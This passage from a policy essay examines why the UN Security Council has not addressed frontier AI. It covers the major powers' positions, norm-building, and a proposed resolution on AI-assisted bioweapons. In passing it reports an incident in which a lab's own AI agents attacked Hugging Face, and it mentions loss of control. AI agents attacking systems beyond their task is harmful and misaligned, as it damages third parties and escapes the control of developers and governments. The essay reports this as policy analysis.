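No one has put a resolution on frontier AI to a vote, so no permanent member has had to veto one. The Council also has no standing agenda item or regular report on AI, so each discussion depends on a president who chooses the subject and has one month to promote it. Even a more determined president would face the same disagreements.

The United States is the biggest obstacle because most frontier labs are American. It opposes international control of AI in any forum, but has no general objection to discussing technology in the Council. For example, it held a briefing on energy and critical minerals during its presidency in March 2026. It wrote in its concept note that these minerals would become more vital as AI and robotics spread, and that a concentrated market could allow political coercion.

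Russia has almost the opposite objection. It favours some binding international rules on technology, but wants governments to negotiate them by consensus in forums open to every state. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* describes the first session, in July 2026, of a permanent UN forum on digital security. Russia and some other countries wanted new rules to be legally binding, while the United States and most Western countries wanted voluntary ones. Russia also blocked some non-governmental organisations from taking part because it considered them biased. Companies and outside experts could therefore have less influence in the forums Russia prefers than they have had in the Council, where its president can usually invite them.

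China has been more willing to discuss AI in the Council, and in 2025 called the Council's role indispensable. But it wants each country to govern AI in its own way. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in 2024, China suggested that more specialised forums would be better.

Russia is more flexible about particular incidents. After thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, Russia used a Council meeting to recommend a UN directory that helps governments contact each other about digital incidents. The Council might similarly find it easier to discuss a specific AI accident than AI in general.

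Military interests make agreement harder still. The Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist rules on it. In 2024, negotiators of the Pact for the Future deleted a passage that called for identifying and addressing the risks of military AI. All UN members took part in those talks, so the permanent members were not necessarily responsible for the deletion. Military interests also affect rules for civilian labs, because an army may use the same model that a company sells to the public.

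The last difficulty is that the Council deals mainly with states and armed groups, while private companies build frontier AI. Hackers can hide behind hijacked computers in several countries, and even if investigators find the machine behind an attack, they may not learn who gave the order. To hold a state responsible, its accusers must also show that it controlled, funded or supported the attackers, or at least knowingly tolerated them.

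This explains the Council's trouble with covert attacks better than its silence about the summer's accidents. OpenAI said its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but no state had done anything for the Council to condemn. Council members could still have asked what a government must do to stop its companies' agents from attacking other countries, since UN members have already agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. But that norm is voluntary, and a government that learns of an accident afterwards has not knowingly allowed it.

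### Whether debate builds norms

The Center argues that the Council's debates matter even when it adopts nothing, because they help form customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Customary law develops when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. If governments keep endorsing "meaningful human control" in Council debates and Assembly resolutions, the Center expects this to add to both the practice and the belief, and to make the opposite position harder to defend.

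The Council's work on small arms gives the argument some support. The Council first debated them in 1999, issued six presidential statements by 2007 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. In the meantime, it wrote arms embargoes and disarmament into its decisions on particular wars. But the general resolution came 14 years after the first debate, and at that rate the Council would adopt its first resolution on AI in 2037.

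The most progress has been on human control over nuclear weapons, since Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for it in 2024. The Council's debates may have helped, but neither president needed them to see the danger of letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Speeches are weak evidence of a custom when states do the opposite of what they say. Guterres told the Council in November that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI targeting. Governments may also mean different things by the same words. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament research institute is compiling a lexicon because people use terms such as "autonomy" and "safety" very differently.

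Debate can also make disagreement more obvious, as it did when the United States reversed its position between the meetings of December 2024 and September 2025. A state that persistently objects to a rule of customary international law while the rule is forming is generally not bound by it.

The Center's argument is therefore more convincing for weapons than for frontier labs. The five permanent members have not repeatedly endorsed any shared wording about what a lab must do. Even if they did, customary law would mainly bind governments, which would still have to regulate the companies.

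### Whether the Council is the right body

The strongest reason to use the Council is that it can quickly bind every state. It adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months after President Bush asked for one. The General Assembly took almost 17 months to appoint the Scientific Panel's members after deciding to create the panel.

An agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, wherever it was negotiated, so the veto is also a weaker objection to using the Security Council than it seems.

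But the Council is a poor place to write general rules for a mostly civilian technology, since 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote on it. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said the Council should not act as "a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive process. In November India's ambassador called for more permanent and elected seats, and said developing countries should not be mere consumers of AI without a say in how others regulate it (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)).

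The permanent members also have a conflict of interest. The United States and China would be writing rules for their own leading AI companies, and could use their vetoes to protect those companies.

Security Council Report suggests that the UN's approach to small arms could be a model for handling cyber threats. The General Assembly would write the general rules, and the Council would apply them in particular conflicts through its sanctions and peacekeeping missions. This would be sensible for AI too, but the Assembly has no rules on frontier labs for the Council to apply, and the vote on Russia's resolution suggests that it will not agree on any soon.

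In an emergency, though, the Council would be hard to replace. If one country's AI agents damaged another's infrastructure, the Council could bring both governments together at short notice and, unless a permanent member vetoed it, order an investigation. It could do this without first agreeing on a general approach to AI governance.

### A resolution on AI-assisted biological weapons

The general rule best suited to the Council is probably a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 and limited to AI-assisted biological weapons. It would combine Morocco's September 2025 suggestion with the ban Amodei requested a year later.

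The Council could build on its existing resolutions. In Resolution 2663 of 2022, it expressed grave concern that terrorists and others might use "rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce" to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 already covers complicity, but laws against helping a criminal normally apply only to people who know they are doing so. They would probably not cover a lab that carelessly released a model that then helped a stranger make a pathogen.

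A new resolution could fill that gap by requiring every state to place duties on the developers of the most capable models. These developers would have to test for such help before release, withhold a model until safeguards reliably blocked that help, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents.

Like Resolution 1540, it would not restrict the permanent members' armed forces, and the US government might be less hostile to it than to other international rules. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised controls against biological threats, and in September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. But the resolution would oblige the United States to pass the kind of law on frontier labs that Congress has not yet passed.

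China's hardest decision would be about open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, so an effective rule would sometimes have to forbid publication. The best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could see such a rule as aimed at its companies. But if a resolution exempted open models, terrorists could use those instead.

Russia voted for Resolution 1540, but it doubts that the Council should deal with AI in general. Since 2022 it has also accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies, and it could use the negotiations to revive that dispute.

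Developing countries would want something in return. India told the Council in November that possible misuse of AI by terrorists was a grave concern, but in the same speech criticised the use of export controls and licensing for strategic advantage. The sponsors could offer to help poorer countries test models and improve their defences against disease.

If adopted, the resolution would do most for countries that have no rules on frontier AI, and would make it harder for developers to avoid regulation by moving. It would have less effect on the largest labs, because the Council could not enforce it against the United States or China. Governments would also need to agree on how much help from a model is too much, and there is no standard test for that.

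The resolution also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve biology and began before any release. But the Council would have found, for the first time, that a commercial AI model's capabilities may threaten international peace, and that finding would make it easier to propose a later resolution on loss of control.
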